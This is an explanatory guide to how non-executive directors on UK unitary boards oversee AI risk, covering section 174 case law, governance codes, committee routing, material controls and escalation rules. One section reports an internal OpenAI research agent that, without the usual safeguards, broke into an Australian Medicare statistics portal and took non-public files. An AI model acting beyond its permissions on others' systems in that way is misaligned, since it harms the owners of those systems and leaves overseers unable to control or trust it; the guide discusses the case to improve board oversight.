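# How non-executive directors oversee AI risk on UK unitary boards: board papers, committees, questioning, minutes and private escalation

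## Unitary boards, directors' duties and what AI risk means for them

A unitary board is a single board on which executive and non-executive directors sit together with the same legal duties. It is the usual form of board in UK companies and in much of the UK public sector. The executives run the organisation, and the non-executives, who are part-time, challenge, advise and oversee them. The non-executives' oversight now includes artificial intelligence (AI), and some boards have a specialist director, meaning here a non-executive with professional experience of AI or cyber security. Such directors may know enough to do part of management's job but must limit themselves to overseeing it.

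### How the board works

In a listed company, the shareholders elect the directors. Two or three executives, usually including the chief executive and the chief financial officer, sit on the board with a larger number of non-executives. Together they approve the strategy, the budget, the largest investments and the annual report. A non-executive who says nothing during an item shares responsibility for the decision with the executive who proposed it. Both kinds of director have the same statutory duties under the Companies Act 2006, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell pointed out in *NEDs Beware* (2026).

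An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, has the same kind of board but no shareholders. The health service appoints the chair and the non-executives. The executives include the chief executive, the finance director, a doctor and a nurse. The Companies Act does not govern a trust's directors, because a trust is not a company, but the company cases are still a useful guide to diligent oversight.

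Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints, dismisses and monitors the managers. Nobody may sit on both. British non-executives sit on one board with the executives whose account they have to test, and they help to take decisions whose results they will later scrutinise. This brings them closer to both the information and management.

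The chair leads the board and sets its agenda, while the chief executive runs the organisation. The senior independent director is a non-executive who acts as a sounding board for the chair and as a route for concerns that cannot go through the chair. The company secretary organises meetings, papers and minutes and advises the board on governance. Committees do much of the detailed work. An audit committee of non-executives examines the accounts, the internal controls and the work of the auditors. Some boards, especially in banking and insurance, add a risk committee to examine the risks the organisation is running or about to take on; elsewhere the audit committee often does this too. The whole board remains responsible for work it hands to a committee.

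### Where AI risk comes from

The most visible source of AI risk is the organisation's own use of AI, whether it builds the systems or buys them. *AI and Directors' Duties*, a note for UK boards from the law firm WilmerHale, gives the example of a company that uses AI to draft its customer terms. An error in the terms is repeated in letters to customers, and customer service staff then rely on it. Several departments handle the error without noticing it, and the company has to deal with complaints, regulatory scrutiny and compensation.

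Organisations also take on AI through suppliers' products. Suppose a hospital licenses software that ranks X-rays by urgency, and the supplier replaces the underlying model in a routine update. The screens look the same, but the software may now miss different cases, even though the hospital never decided to change anything. WilmerHale recommends vendor checks and contract terms on security, access rights, incident notification and change management. Of these, change management is the one that would catch the update. Directors cannot transfer their own duty to a supplier when they outsource work, but some governance staff seem unsure of this. In *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, a study for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries, Dotto (2026) asked who would be legally accountable for an AI-related disclosure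 error, and nine answers named the vendor.

Attackers also use AI against organisations, including those that have none of their own. In early 2024 fraudsters took about HK$200 million (around £20 million) from the British engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong had joined a video call on which the other participants, including the supposed chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. The relevant control was the procedure for releasing large payments, and an inventory of Arup's own AI systems would not have revealed the risk.

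### Section 174 and the specialist

The duty that bears most directly on oversight is in section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006*. A director must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence, and the measure is what a reasonably diligent person would do if that person had two things:

- (a) the general knowledge, skill and experience that one may reasonably expect of someone carrying out this director's functions in this company; and
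- (b) "the general knowledge, skill and experience that the director has".

The government's explanatory notes to section 174 describe paragraph (a) as an objective test and paragraph (b) as a subjective one. The courts traditionally applied only the subjective test, so they expected less of directors who knew little. The objective test came later, through section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, on which Parliament modelled the wording of section 174.

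Because the two tests are joined by "and", the objective test sets a minimum standard that a director's ignorance cannot lower, and the subjective test can only raise it. *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, by the barristers Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson, reports that Mr Justice Leech also read the matching words of the Insolvency Act as a minimum objective standard in his 2024 judgment on the collapse of the retailer BHS.

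Suppose an insurer's management proposes a model to detect fraudulent claims and reports that it is 97 per cent accurate. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a model that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. A non-executive who made a career in retail might reasonably miss this, but one who used to run a data science team has the knowledge to see that the 97 per cent figure is almost no evidence that the model works. The law measures that director against a diligent person with the same knowledge, so if neither director raises the problem, the specialist's silence is harder to defend.

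Expertise raises the standard expected of a specialist non-executive, but their function is still oversight rather than management. That can change with their conduct, because courts look past a director's title to what the director actually does, as Alexander and colleagues report from the BHS judgment. A non-executive who begins choosing security tools or instructing the technical team is taking on new functions, and the objective test then includes what can be expected of someone who carries out those functions. A formal role such as board lead for AI can have a similar but milder effect.

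The other directors may not leave AI to the specialist either. Mr Justice Leech restated the rule that even a director whose responsibilities are limited to one area of expertise cannot leave the board's decisions to fellow directors. The Court of Appeal had earlier said in *Re Westmid Packing Services* (1998), quoted in Outer Temple Chambers (2022), that the board's collective responsibility must rest on individual responsibility, and that each director has a duty to keep informed and to join in supervising the company's affairs.

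### How far a director may rely on others

No director can check everything, so directors need to know when it is reasonable to trust other people. The leading case is *Re Barings plc (No 5)*. Barings, then the oldest investment bank in the UK, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran up losses of around £827 million. The University of Zurich's teaching case study *Directors' Duties* describes what his superiors had let pass. Leeson controlled both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which recorded and settled them. Nobody objectively assessed his activities despite unusually high reported profits, or challenged his requests for cash, which reached £300 million in total. Mr Justice Jonathan Parker disqualified three directors from managing companies, for four, five and six years.

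The case digest *In Re Barings Plc* reproduces his three-part statement of the law. Directors have a continuing duty, collectively and individually, to acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job. They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise how the work is done. How much they must supervise depends on the facts, including the director's role.

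The three directors held management positions, and the court was deciding whether they were fit to run companies, not whether they owed damages. A part-time non-executive would not face the same expectations, but the failures have clear parallels in AI. A team that builds a model and is also the only source of evidence on its performance is like someone running both the front office and the back office. If the results look too good and nobody else has examined the system, directors have reason to ask for a second opinion.

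*Equitable Life v Bowley* (2003) raised the question for non-executives. Equitable Life, a mutual insurer, had promised some policyholders a guaranteed annuity rate. When the guarantee became expensive, the board cut those policyholders' final bonuses to cancel out the guarantee's value. The House of Lords ruled in July 2000 that this breached the society's constitution, which exposed the society to another £1.5 billion of liabilities. The society then sued nine former non-executives, among others, for failing to take legal advice in time and failing to prepare for defeat in court.

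The non-executive directors asked the court to throw the claim out before trial. According to CMS's *Liabilities of non-executive directors*, a law firm's note on the ruling, they said they had relied on the society's actuaries, who had dismissed their concerns. They also argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to spot one paragraph in long, complex papers for a meeting that some of them did not routinely attend.

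Mr Justice Langley refused. The directors had cited a 1925 case under which a director could leave a matter to a trusted official unless there were grounds for suspicion. Langley held that this was not modern law if it meant relying on the official without question. In a passage cited in Mondaq's *UK decision puts life company non executive directors on notice*, he thought it at least arguable that a company may look to its non-executives for independent judgment and supervision of the executives. How far they could rely on professionals depended on the facts, and CMS suggested that a trial might need to examine whether these directors' backgrounds equipped them to question an actuary. A specialist director relying on the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs cyber security, would face much the same inquiry.

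*Bowley* is a weaker authority than its fame suggests. Langley held only that the society's case was fit for trial, stressing that he was not calling it right "or even probably right", and no finding against the non-executives followed. By November 2005, according to The CFO's *Director's liability* (2005), the society had settled with six former directors on "drop hands" terms, under which both sides abandon the litigation. A comment writer in The Independent put the cost of the society's "fruitless" legal actions at £45 million.

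Courts have been harshest on non-executives who ignored warnings. In *Secretary of State v Swan* (2005), the court disqualified the audit committee chair of Finelist, a former listed company, for three years. CMS's *Delegation or abdication* (2005) reports that he had failed to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and the finance director's conduct. In *Selby* (2021), a non-executive chair was disqualified for four years for not investigating red flags, although Irwin Mitchell notes that he took no personal part in the fraud. The judge found him "blind as to what was actually happening" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and disqualified him despite his reliance on the executives. The non-executives in *Sharp v Blank* (2019), the shareholder litigation over Lloyds' takeover of the bank HBOS, escaped liability, but only after the court had examined the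 board papers, the questions they had asked and their grounds for reliance.

There is also a limit to what non-executives must know. After the contractor Carillion collapsed, the Insolvency Service sought to disqualify five of its non-executives, arguing that they had a strict duty to know the company's true financial position at all times. It dropped the case shortly before the trial due in October 2023. HSF Kramer's *Directors duties under siege the status quo prevails* (2024) argues that no such duty exists, because it would require directors to be omniscient. No court ruled on the point, but this reading is sound because section 174 requires reasonable care, and a duty to know everything would go beyond that.

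Directors who rely on reputable professionals have, on the face of it, done their duty. But the weight of the advice depends on the scope of the engagement, the adviser's instructions and assumptions, what the advice covered and how far the directors actually relied on it, according to Alexander and colleagues' summary of the BHS judgment. The same factors apply to an external review of an AI system. For example, if the reviewer tested the model in March on data that the company chose, the report is weak support for a decision in November about a different group of customers.

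To establish breach, a claimant must also show that no reasonable director, judged by the standard that applies to the director in question, would have reached the same decision, so showing that the director was wrong about an AI system is not enough.

### Whether directors need technical understanding

These cases concern money, and people in governance disagree about what they imply for AI. Dotto held 16 roundtables with 61 participants between February and May 2026 and found two camps, both of which rejected passive reliance. One argued that directors need a substantive understanding of AI systems because they cannot otherwise question the outputs meaningfully. The other argued that assurance frameworks and expert intermediaries are enough if the oversight around them is robust.

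The argument that directors should understand AI is close to the first proposition in *Barings*, that directors need enough knowledge of the business to do their job. Where AI sets prices or sorts patients, it is part of the business. Even with assurance, someone on the board has to understand the AI well enough to judge whether the assurer tested the right thing.

Supporters of assurance can answer that boards have always depended on specialists. Few directors could rebuild an actuarial model, and the law does not require them to. Dotto accepts the parallel but argues that AI widens the gap in understanding, because it spreads across every function and even experts rarely understand it fully. That last point also supports assurance. If experts cannot fully explain a system, a few days' training will not enable a director to do so, and evidence from testing becomes more valuable than understanding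 how the system works.

Dotto's own conclusion leans towards understanding: "Technological ignorance is becoming less and less defensible" where AI materially informs decisions. This is plausible as a forecast, but it goes further than the evidence as a statement of law, because the evidence is the views of governance professionals, not court rulings. WilmerHale's lawyers write, more narrowly, that section 174 does not require technical expertise but does require a working understanding of the company's material uses of AI and the risks they create.

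That seems the better reading of the cases. A director should know what a system decides, what happens when it is wrong, who has tested it and what the tests did not cover. They can usually leave how the model computes its answer to others. The dispute matters less for specialist directors, because the subjective test already takes account of their technical knowledge.

The survey that accompanied the roundtables suggests that the assurance camp is relying on structures many organisations lack. Of 73 respondents, 38 said management alone was responsible for AI oversight. Dotto's conclusion gives 76 per cent for management-level oversight, which does not match the 52 per cent in the survey chart. Fifty-three of the 73 also said their organisation had carried out no third-party AI risk assessment, though the wording could mean either an assessment of suppliers or one by an outsider. Understanding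 is also limited. Respondents gave their AI training an average of 2.4 out of 5 for preparing them to challenge outputs and use AI in governance. All 73 gave a score, but only 49 reported any training, so the average probably understates how useful the training was to those who received it.

### Two codes and their legal force

Section 174 supplies a standard and no method. Two codes give boards more to work with, and they differ in legal force.

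The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) covers companies in two listing categories, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds. The FRC's web page for the Code explains that the UK Listing Rules require these companies to apply its broad Principles, but let them "comply or explain" on the more detailed Provisions. A company can either follow a Provision or depart from it and give its reasons in the annual report. A good explanation covers the background, the rationale, any added risks and how the company is reducing them, and when it expects to comply. Investors then decide whether they are satisfied.

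The 2024 edition applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Provision 29, on the board's declaration about its material controls, applies from a year later. The Code does not list cyber risk by name, because the FRC leaves each board to identify its own principal risks. It does describe board expertise as one way to mitigate cyber risk. Large private companies report against other arrangements, often the Wates Principles, and NHS trusts have their own code, which is also comply or explain.

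The government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (April 2025) is voluntary guidance for boards of medium and large organisations in the public and private sectors. It has 22 actions in five areas. No listing rule requires boards to follow it, and a board that ignores it does not have to explain why in the annual report. A court could still treat the code as evidence of what a reasonably diligent director does, although that is an inference from section 174 and not part of the code itself.

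| Area | What it involves for directors |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Agree who owns cyber risk and how much of it the organisation will accept; gain assurance on critical systems and suppliers |
| Strategy | Gain assurance that the cyber strategy fits the wider strategy, has the resources it needs and is working |
| People | Promote a security culture; take training to improve their own cyber literacy |
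| Incident planning, response and recovery | Gain assurance that the organisation has a response plan and exercises it at least once a year; support critical decisions during an incident |
| Assurance and oversight | Set up a governance structure; require formal reports at least quarterly; hold regular two-way dialogue with senior executives, including the CISO |

Sixteen of the 22 actions include the words "gain assurance", which fairly describes a non-executive's job. The code's glossary defines the phrase loosely, as obtaining "confidence or verification" that controls work, often through audits, reviews or outside validation. Confidence is weaker than verification because a persuasive CISO can inspire it without independent evidence. After *Barings*, a director would be unwise to rely on confidence alone.

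The code also covers only part of AI risk. It applies to an attack like the one on Arup, or a breach through a supplier, but offers little help with a secure model that gives customers the wrong answer. A board that hands AI to whoever handles cyber security may therefore leave nobody responsible for the organisation's own AI errors. The code's call for "ownership" of cyber at both executive and non-executive level also needs careful interpretation on a unitary board, because the executive can own the programme but the non-executive can own only the board's scrutiny of it.

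## Deciding which AI matters reach the board and which committee takes them

Committee routing means deciding which AI matters go to the full board, which go to a committee and which stay with management. Directors can route only the systems they know about, so routing starts with an inventory of the organisation's AI uses.

### The inventory

Management compiles the inventory, and the non-executives need to check how reliable it is. Each entry should describe one use of AI rather than one product, because a single licence may let one team tidy up emails and another screen job applicants. A good entry lists the supplier and the model, the people affected, what the system can do without a person's approval, how staff would manage without it, and who last tested it.

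It should also name one executive who answers for the whole process. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, say that in larger organisations the IT department blames the data, the data team disowns the problem, and the leadership hands it back to IT. They also cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which found that three-quarters of the firms used AI and 46 per cent only partly understood the systems they had deployed. If nobody can complete a system's entry in the inventory, that system deserves the board's early attention.

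A list built from purchasing records will omit AI features that suppliers add to software the organisation already owns, and "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval. Most respondents to the survey by Dotto said shadow AI occurred at least occasionally. Expense claims, network logs and questions to suppliers will reveal some of what is missing. The list should also include trials and internal tests, even when no customer sees them.

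Directors do not need the whole inventory in the board pack. If the inventory has 200 entries, they could see the total, the changes since the last report and the entries above the thresholds. A committee could also pick five of the remaining entries each year and ask internal audit whether management has described them correctly. This check is useful because management classifies the entries itself and avoids having to write a committee paper when it gives one a low classification.

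### Thresholds for taking a use to the board

Five tests cover most of what makes one AI use more serious than another.

| Test | What management should establish | A use that would probably go up |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Whether an error could injure someone or deny them care, credit, work or a benefit | Ranking hospital scans by urgency |
| Money at stake | The total that passes through the system in a year | Approving many small refunds |
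| Autonomy | What the system does before a person looks | An agent that changes customers' accounts |
| Reversibility | Whether staff could undo an error, and how soon they would notice it | Deleting records or releasing payments |
| Dependence on one supplier | Which services would stop if the supplier withdrew or changed its model | One provider's model behind several core services |

Autonomy is the hardest of these to judge from a description, since almost every proposal includes a "human in the loop". Walker and Fallon Smith suggest asking how many decisions the system makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when the reviewers run out of time. If a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and three reviewers each work seven hours at five minutes a case, they can review 252 of them, about 13 per cent. Dotto's roundtable participants described the result as an "action void",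 where systems act on decisions before human oversight begins. Some of their organisations let AI act alone above a set level of confidence, while others allowed it only to draft.

Financial firms have had more specific advice on autonomy. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, set out a spectrum of AI autonomy. In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) advised firms to consider mapping their "autonomy footprint". A board outside finance could do the same by adding a column for autonomy to its AI inventory and watching which systems move from drafting to acting.

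Scoring each test from one to five and adding the scores is common, but it can hide the worst cases. With five tests, a use that scores five for harm and one for everything else totals nine, while a use that scores two on every test totals ten. It is safer to escalate a use if it crosses the threshold on any one test, and to raise the thresholds if too many uses are escalated.

Crossing a line should also lead to more than another paper for the committee. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each risk threshold with a control threshold, so that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. The framework was written for companies that develop the most advanced models, but the same approach works for an insurer. For instance, once an agent makes more than 500 payments a day without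 review, its fraud checks might have to catch at least 95 per cent of the false claims that testers plant. The figures will be rough at first, but a committee can at least check whether management met them.

Management should apply the tests again whenever a use changes. A low-risk entry can become one for the board if the system is used for a new group of customers, its model is replaced, or it is allowed to send letters rather than only draft them.

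### Choosing between the board, its committees and management

Directors have to approve an important AI use, monitor its performance and examine the evidence that its controls work. A board can give these jobs to different bodies.

The full board should take decisions that change what the organisation does or how much risk it accepts, such as letting AI settle claims. Every director shares responsibility for such a decision, and the executives who will carry it out are present. The drawback is that a board with twenty minutes for AI on a crowded agenda can debate a proposal but cannot work through test results.

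The audit committee is better placed to do that. It works closely with internal audit and is used to asking for evidence. It may also become responsible for overseeing AI by default, because under the UK Corporate Governance Code it reviews risk management and internal control unless the board or a separate risk committee does so. But the Code requires at least one member to have recent and relevant financial experience and has no similar requirement for technology. The committee's agenda is also crowded with the accounts, the external auditors and, increasingly, other controls. If it oversees 40 important controls and spends an hour on them at each of four meetings a year, each control gets six minutes a year on average.

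A risk committee looks further ahead. It can examine an AI use before launch and compare its risk with the organisation's existing risks, so it is usually the right committee for uses above the thresholds. However, the results of control testing often go to the audit committee, so the directors who accepted the risk may never see whether the controls worked.

A technology committee can spend more time on AI and hear regularly from the CISO, and some research has linked cyber committees to fewer breaches. But it needs several directors who can follow the material. If two members defer to one specialist, the committee's view is really the specialist's. The committee may also drift into reviewing designs and suppliers, which is management's work, and may regard a model's unfairness to customers as outside its remit because the software works.

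It is right to leave most AI uses in the inventory with management. If the board approved every drafting tool, it would be doing management's job, and staff would wait months for permission to do harmless things. The risk is that management then judges both the system and its own classification of it, which is why the annual sample of uses below the thresholds is worthwhile.

Dividing AI oversight among committees creates gaps. An AI pricing model might go to the technology committee for security and to the audit committee for its effect on revenue, while nobody examines whether it overcharges older customers. To prevent this, each committee's terms of reference, which set out in writing its responsibilities and what it may decide, should mention AI errors as well as cyber attacks. One committee should take anything that the others' terms do not cover. The company secretary can then add the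 responsible committee to each inventory entry above the thresholds and check for entries without one.

If a specialist director does not sit on the committee that decides AI matters, the simplest remedy is to appoint them to it. Otherwise, the committee chair can invite the specialist for the AI items, or the specialist can read the paper and send the chair questions before the meeting. Advising the technical team privately is a poor substitute, because the committee never hears the advice and the specialist starts to take on a management role.

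Staying off the committee does not remove a specialist director's legal exposure. If the specialist reads in the committee's minutes that it approved a system on evidence the specialist knows to be worthless, that knowledge counts under section 174. The sensible course is to tell the committee chair and, if that fails, to ask for the matter to come to the full board.

### Who oversees AI now

Of 73 survey respondents, 38 told Dotto that management alone oversaw AI, 18 named a specific board committee such as audit or risk, and 17 named the full board.

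Those figures support only a modest conclusion, because the 73 respondents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share for "management only" could lie anywhere between about 41 and 64 per cent. The respondents included 38 people from companies, 16 from the public sector, 11 from charities and 8 from education, and Dotto does not break down the oversight answers by sector. The question also allowed only one answer, although oversight ought to happen at more than one level. A respondent whose board approves the policy and whose managers supervise each system might reasonably have chosen either the board or management.

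Respondents were also split on who is legally accountable for an AI-related disclosure error. There were 29 answers for the board, 28 for management and 13 for the chief executive, although Dotto describes accountability as "overwhelmingly anchored in the board". Governance professionals are the people directors would ask, so their disagreement is a good reason to settle the question in the terms of reference.

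### Provision 29 and material controls

For companies under the Code, Provision 29 limits how much the board can leave to management. It concerns material controls, meaning controls important enough that their failure could seriously harm the company. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* sets out what boards have to do, which comes down to four steps:

1. Throughout the year, the board monitors the company's risk management and internal control framework.
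2. At least once a year, it reviews how effective the framework is. The monitoring and the review cover all material controls, including operational and compliance controls, so an AI control can count even if it never affects the accounts.
3. In the annual report, the board describes how it did this and declares whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date.
4. It also describes any material control that was not working effectively on that date, and what the company has done or will do about it.

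The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will therefore publish its first declaration in 2027, covering the position at 31 December 2026.

The FRC will not tell companies which controls are material or how many they should have. It believes most companies have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, and some financial companies more. But its guidance on the Code mentions AI among the technology risks for which a company might have material controls.

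A board can decide whether an AI control is material by asking what would happen if the control stopped working, how large the damage could become before anyone noticed, and whether another control would catch the failure. A limit on what an AI agent may pay out could easily be material, but a policy telling staff to use AI responsibly probably would not be, because little would change if it failed. Sometimes the AI is the control, as when a bank relies on a model to block fraudulent transfers. The board then has to know both whether the model works and whether someone supervises it.

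PwC's *Provision 29, "material controls declaration"* describes how some companies approached the first year, based on a roundtable of FTSE 350 audit committee chairs in January 2026. Most had run the process through the audit and risk committee, though many had brought in the full board early to agree what was material and what counted as failure. The chairs widely regarded cyber attack response plans, including the minimum operations the company needs to survive, as material controls. They also agreed that if a committee's review is itself a material control, the quality of the review and the action that follows matter as well as the committee's existence. A committee that receives an AI report every quarter and never asks for anything would struggle to meet that standard.

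The company decides how much assurance it needs. Assurance here means evidence, from someone other than the person who runs a control, that the control works. The FRC does not require external assurance. Many of the chairs thought that risk owners' assessments of their own controls should not be the only evidence, and internal audit usually does further testing.

AI makes it harder to show that a control was effective on a single date. The chairs agreed that companies need not do all their testing on the balance sheet date, but they wanted some of it done close to the year end where feasible. If internal audit tests a model in September and the supplier replaces it in November, the September result is weak evidence that the control worked on 31 December. The company would have to test again or show that the control, such as a fixed payment limit, does not depend on the model.

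The balance sheet date also affects what shareholders learn, because the FRC does not expect a company to report a failure it has fixed by then, unless the problem has already become public. A failure that lasted from March to October may therefore never appear in the annual report. Directors should still see all of the year's failures, since a control that had to be fixed twice may fail again the next year.

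### What financial regulators add

In financial firms, the choice of committee also affects which non-executive has to explain the oversight of AI to the regulator. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, and each has a statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms under the regime must have designated senior managers for activities that involve AI (Faegre Drinker, 2025). In banks and insurers, the chairs of the audit and risk committees usually hold approved roles, while ordinary non-executives usually do not.

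Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital must also meet the expectations in SS1/23, a statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness. According to the software vendor SureCloud, SS1/23 expects a firm to keep an inventory of models, classify them by potential impact and have clear accountability for model risk up to the board. Other organisations can use the same approach, which is close to the inventory and thresholds described above.

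The FCA has so far declined to write separate rules for AI. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists the seven recommendations he published in July. One was to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks. Mills found the present framework sound and proposed no AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that he expected the framework to come under growing strain as AI becomes more autonomous. Kirk and colleagues highlight his point that if many firms rely on the same AI, supervising them one at a time will miss the common risk. A board that reviews its AI uses one at a time has the same problem.

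In October 2026 the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle thought the publication did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in November the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI, which takes actions as well as giving answers, that responsibility for their obligations stays with the business and its senior managers.

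Rundle has a point about the hardest case, because nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable steps for a manager whose AI agent takes thousands of actions a day. A firm that can show who approved the agent, within what limits and on what evidence will still be in a better position than one that waited for this to be settled.

### Boards at the companies that build the models

Published commitments give a UK board that relies on a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic only limited assurance that the developer's own directors are watching the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risk and credited only three with oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent on this measure. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because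 its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee, so a strict count would be two. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit.

Developers have revised some of these documents. In version 3, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons at length. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". As Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither change created a board committee. The scores measure what companies have published, and their practice may be better or worse. The practical course for a customer's board is to ask the supplier for evidence about the product the customer is buying.

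### What must reach directors between meetings

Even a well-designed committee is little use in an emergency if its next meeting is ten weeks away. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

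Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one public body, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

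Nobody at the agency noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. On 14 September, staff began validating the report and the agency's CISO gave other technology executives an initial warning. Staff confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

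Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it told the agency. Faster reporting to directors could have shortened only the second delay, when people inside the company already knew, because the first was a failure of detection. The 83 days also fit within a quarter, so a board that received formal reports every three months could have heard nothing until after the email went out.

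The damage was small. Australia's deputy prime minister said the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He still called the delay utterly unacceptable, and the government set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal. A reporting rule based only on harm would have ranked the incident low, but it was serious because an AI system had exceeded its authority on somebody else's computers.

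A board can agree a short rule in advance. The times below are a starting point for a medium-sized organisation. Each runs from the first credible report, because confirmation can take several days.

| Event | Who hears | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has seriously harmed someone, or may do so while it keeps running | The chair, then every director | The same day for the chair; 24 hours for the rest |
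| An AI system has acted outside its permissions, internally or on another organisation's systems | The chair and the chair of the responsible committee | 24 hours, even without a known loss |
| An AI incident may require a report to a regulator or the market | Every director | Before the report goes out, unless that would delay it |
| A material control over AI has failed, or someone has switched it off | The chairs of the audit and responsible committees | Two working days |
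| A supplier has withdrawn or replaced the model behind a use above the thresholds | The chair of the responsible committee | Five working days |
| A near miss, or an error in a use below the thresholds | The responsible committee, in summary | Its next meeting |

The law sets some deadlines. An organisation that must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of it, which leaves little time to work out who should ring the chair. The rule should therefore name the executive who rings the chair, and a deputy. In a group whose subsidiaries run themselves, PwC's account suggests agreeing at the outset when and how they must report to the parent.

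The first message can be short, covering what happened, whether the system is still running, what nobody knows yet, who is in charge and when the next update will come. Directors who receive it should not take over the response. Walker and Fallon Smith argue that someone senior needs the authority to press the "kill-switch". On a unitary board, that person should be an executive, and the non-executives should know who it is before an incident.

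### Five AI uses at an insurer

A hypothetical listed insurer makes about £80 million a year in profit and has audit and risk committees but no technology committee. Its board wants to see any use of AI that could seriously harm a customer, handles more than £5 million a year or acts without a person's approval. The committees take the cases that do not need the whole board.

| AI use | Why it goes up or stays down | Who approves it | Who follows it |
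|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts staff emails | Staff check every draft | Management | Management, with occasional checks by internal audit |
| Model that flags possible fraud for investigators | An honest customer may wait weeks for money after a fire | Risk committee | Risk committee |
| Agent that settles claims of up to £1,000 | It acts alone and pays out £24 million a year | Full board | Risk committee for performance; audit committee for payment controls |
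| Model that estimates future claims for the accounts | An error would change the reported profit | Audit committee | Audit committee |
| Trial agent that collects competitors' prices online | It acts alone on other companies' websites | Risk committee sets the limits; management runs the trial | Risk committee |

A threshold based on the size of each payment would have missed the settlement agent, which handles 40,000 claims a year at an average of £600, or £24 million in total. The main protection is a daily payment cap of £150,000. Without it, a gang that learned how to get false claims past the agent could submit 10,000 over a weekend and take £10 million, an eighth of the year's profit, before anyone returned to work. No other control would stop the payments in time, so the audit committee treats the cap as a material control and asks internal audit to test it shortly before the year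 end.

The price-collecting agent has a tiny budget and no customers, and the team running it had left it off the inventory. The risk committee lets the trial continue on the condition that the agent uses only a fixed list of public websites, has no passwords, and has its logs checked daily. If the agent gets past a login page, the chair hears about it within 24 hours.

When the risk committee sorts the inventory by supplier, it notices for the first time that the email-drafting assistant, the settlement agent and the price-collecting agent all use the same supplier's model. Losing the email-drafting assistant would be a nuisance, but without the settlement agent, people would have to handle about 770 claims a week. At 25 minutes each, that is work for nine full-time staff, and the committee asks management where they would come from.

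The insurer's specialist director sits on the audit committee, so has no vote on the fraud model or the pricing trial. The chair of the risk committee invites the specialist to the discussion of both. The specialist votes on the settlement agent when it comes to the full board.

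## Reading the board paper before the meeting

Once an AI matter reaches the right committee, non-executives get most of what they know about it from one paper in the board pack, the set of papers directors receive before a meeting. They usually have a few days to read the whole pack, so they can give the AI paper only part of that time.

### How long directors have

The average board pack ran to 220 pages in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2019, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance that the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland produced with Board Intelligence. Pantelides works for Board Intelligence, which sells reporting software and services to boards and so has a commercial interest in boards believing that their packs are poor.

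Anecdotal evidence suggests that directors spend about four hours reading before each meeting. For a 220-page pack, that is about 65 seconds a page, or 13 minutes for a 12-page AI paper. Pantelides estimates that reading the whole pack would take seven to 20 hours, and at that pace the AI paper would need 23 to 65 minutes.

In answers to an online self-assessment tool going back to 2018, 63 per cent of respondents were not confident that directors had fully read and digested the board pack, and 54 per cent compared its key messages to needles in a haystack. People who choose to assess their board's reporting may already suspect a problem, so the true figures for UK boards could be lower. Three-quarters of respondents also said the papers were easy to read, but a clearly written paper can still leave the reader unsure what matters.

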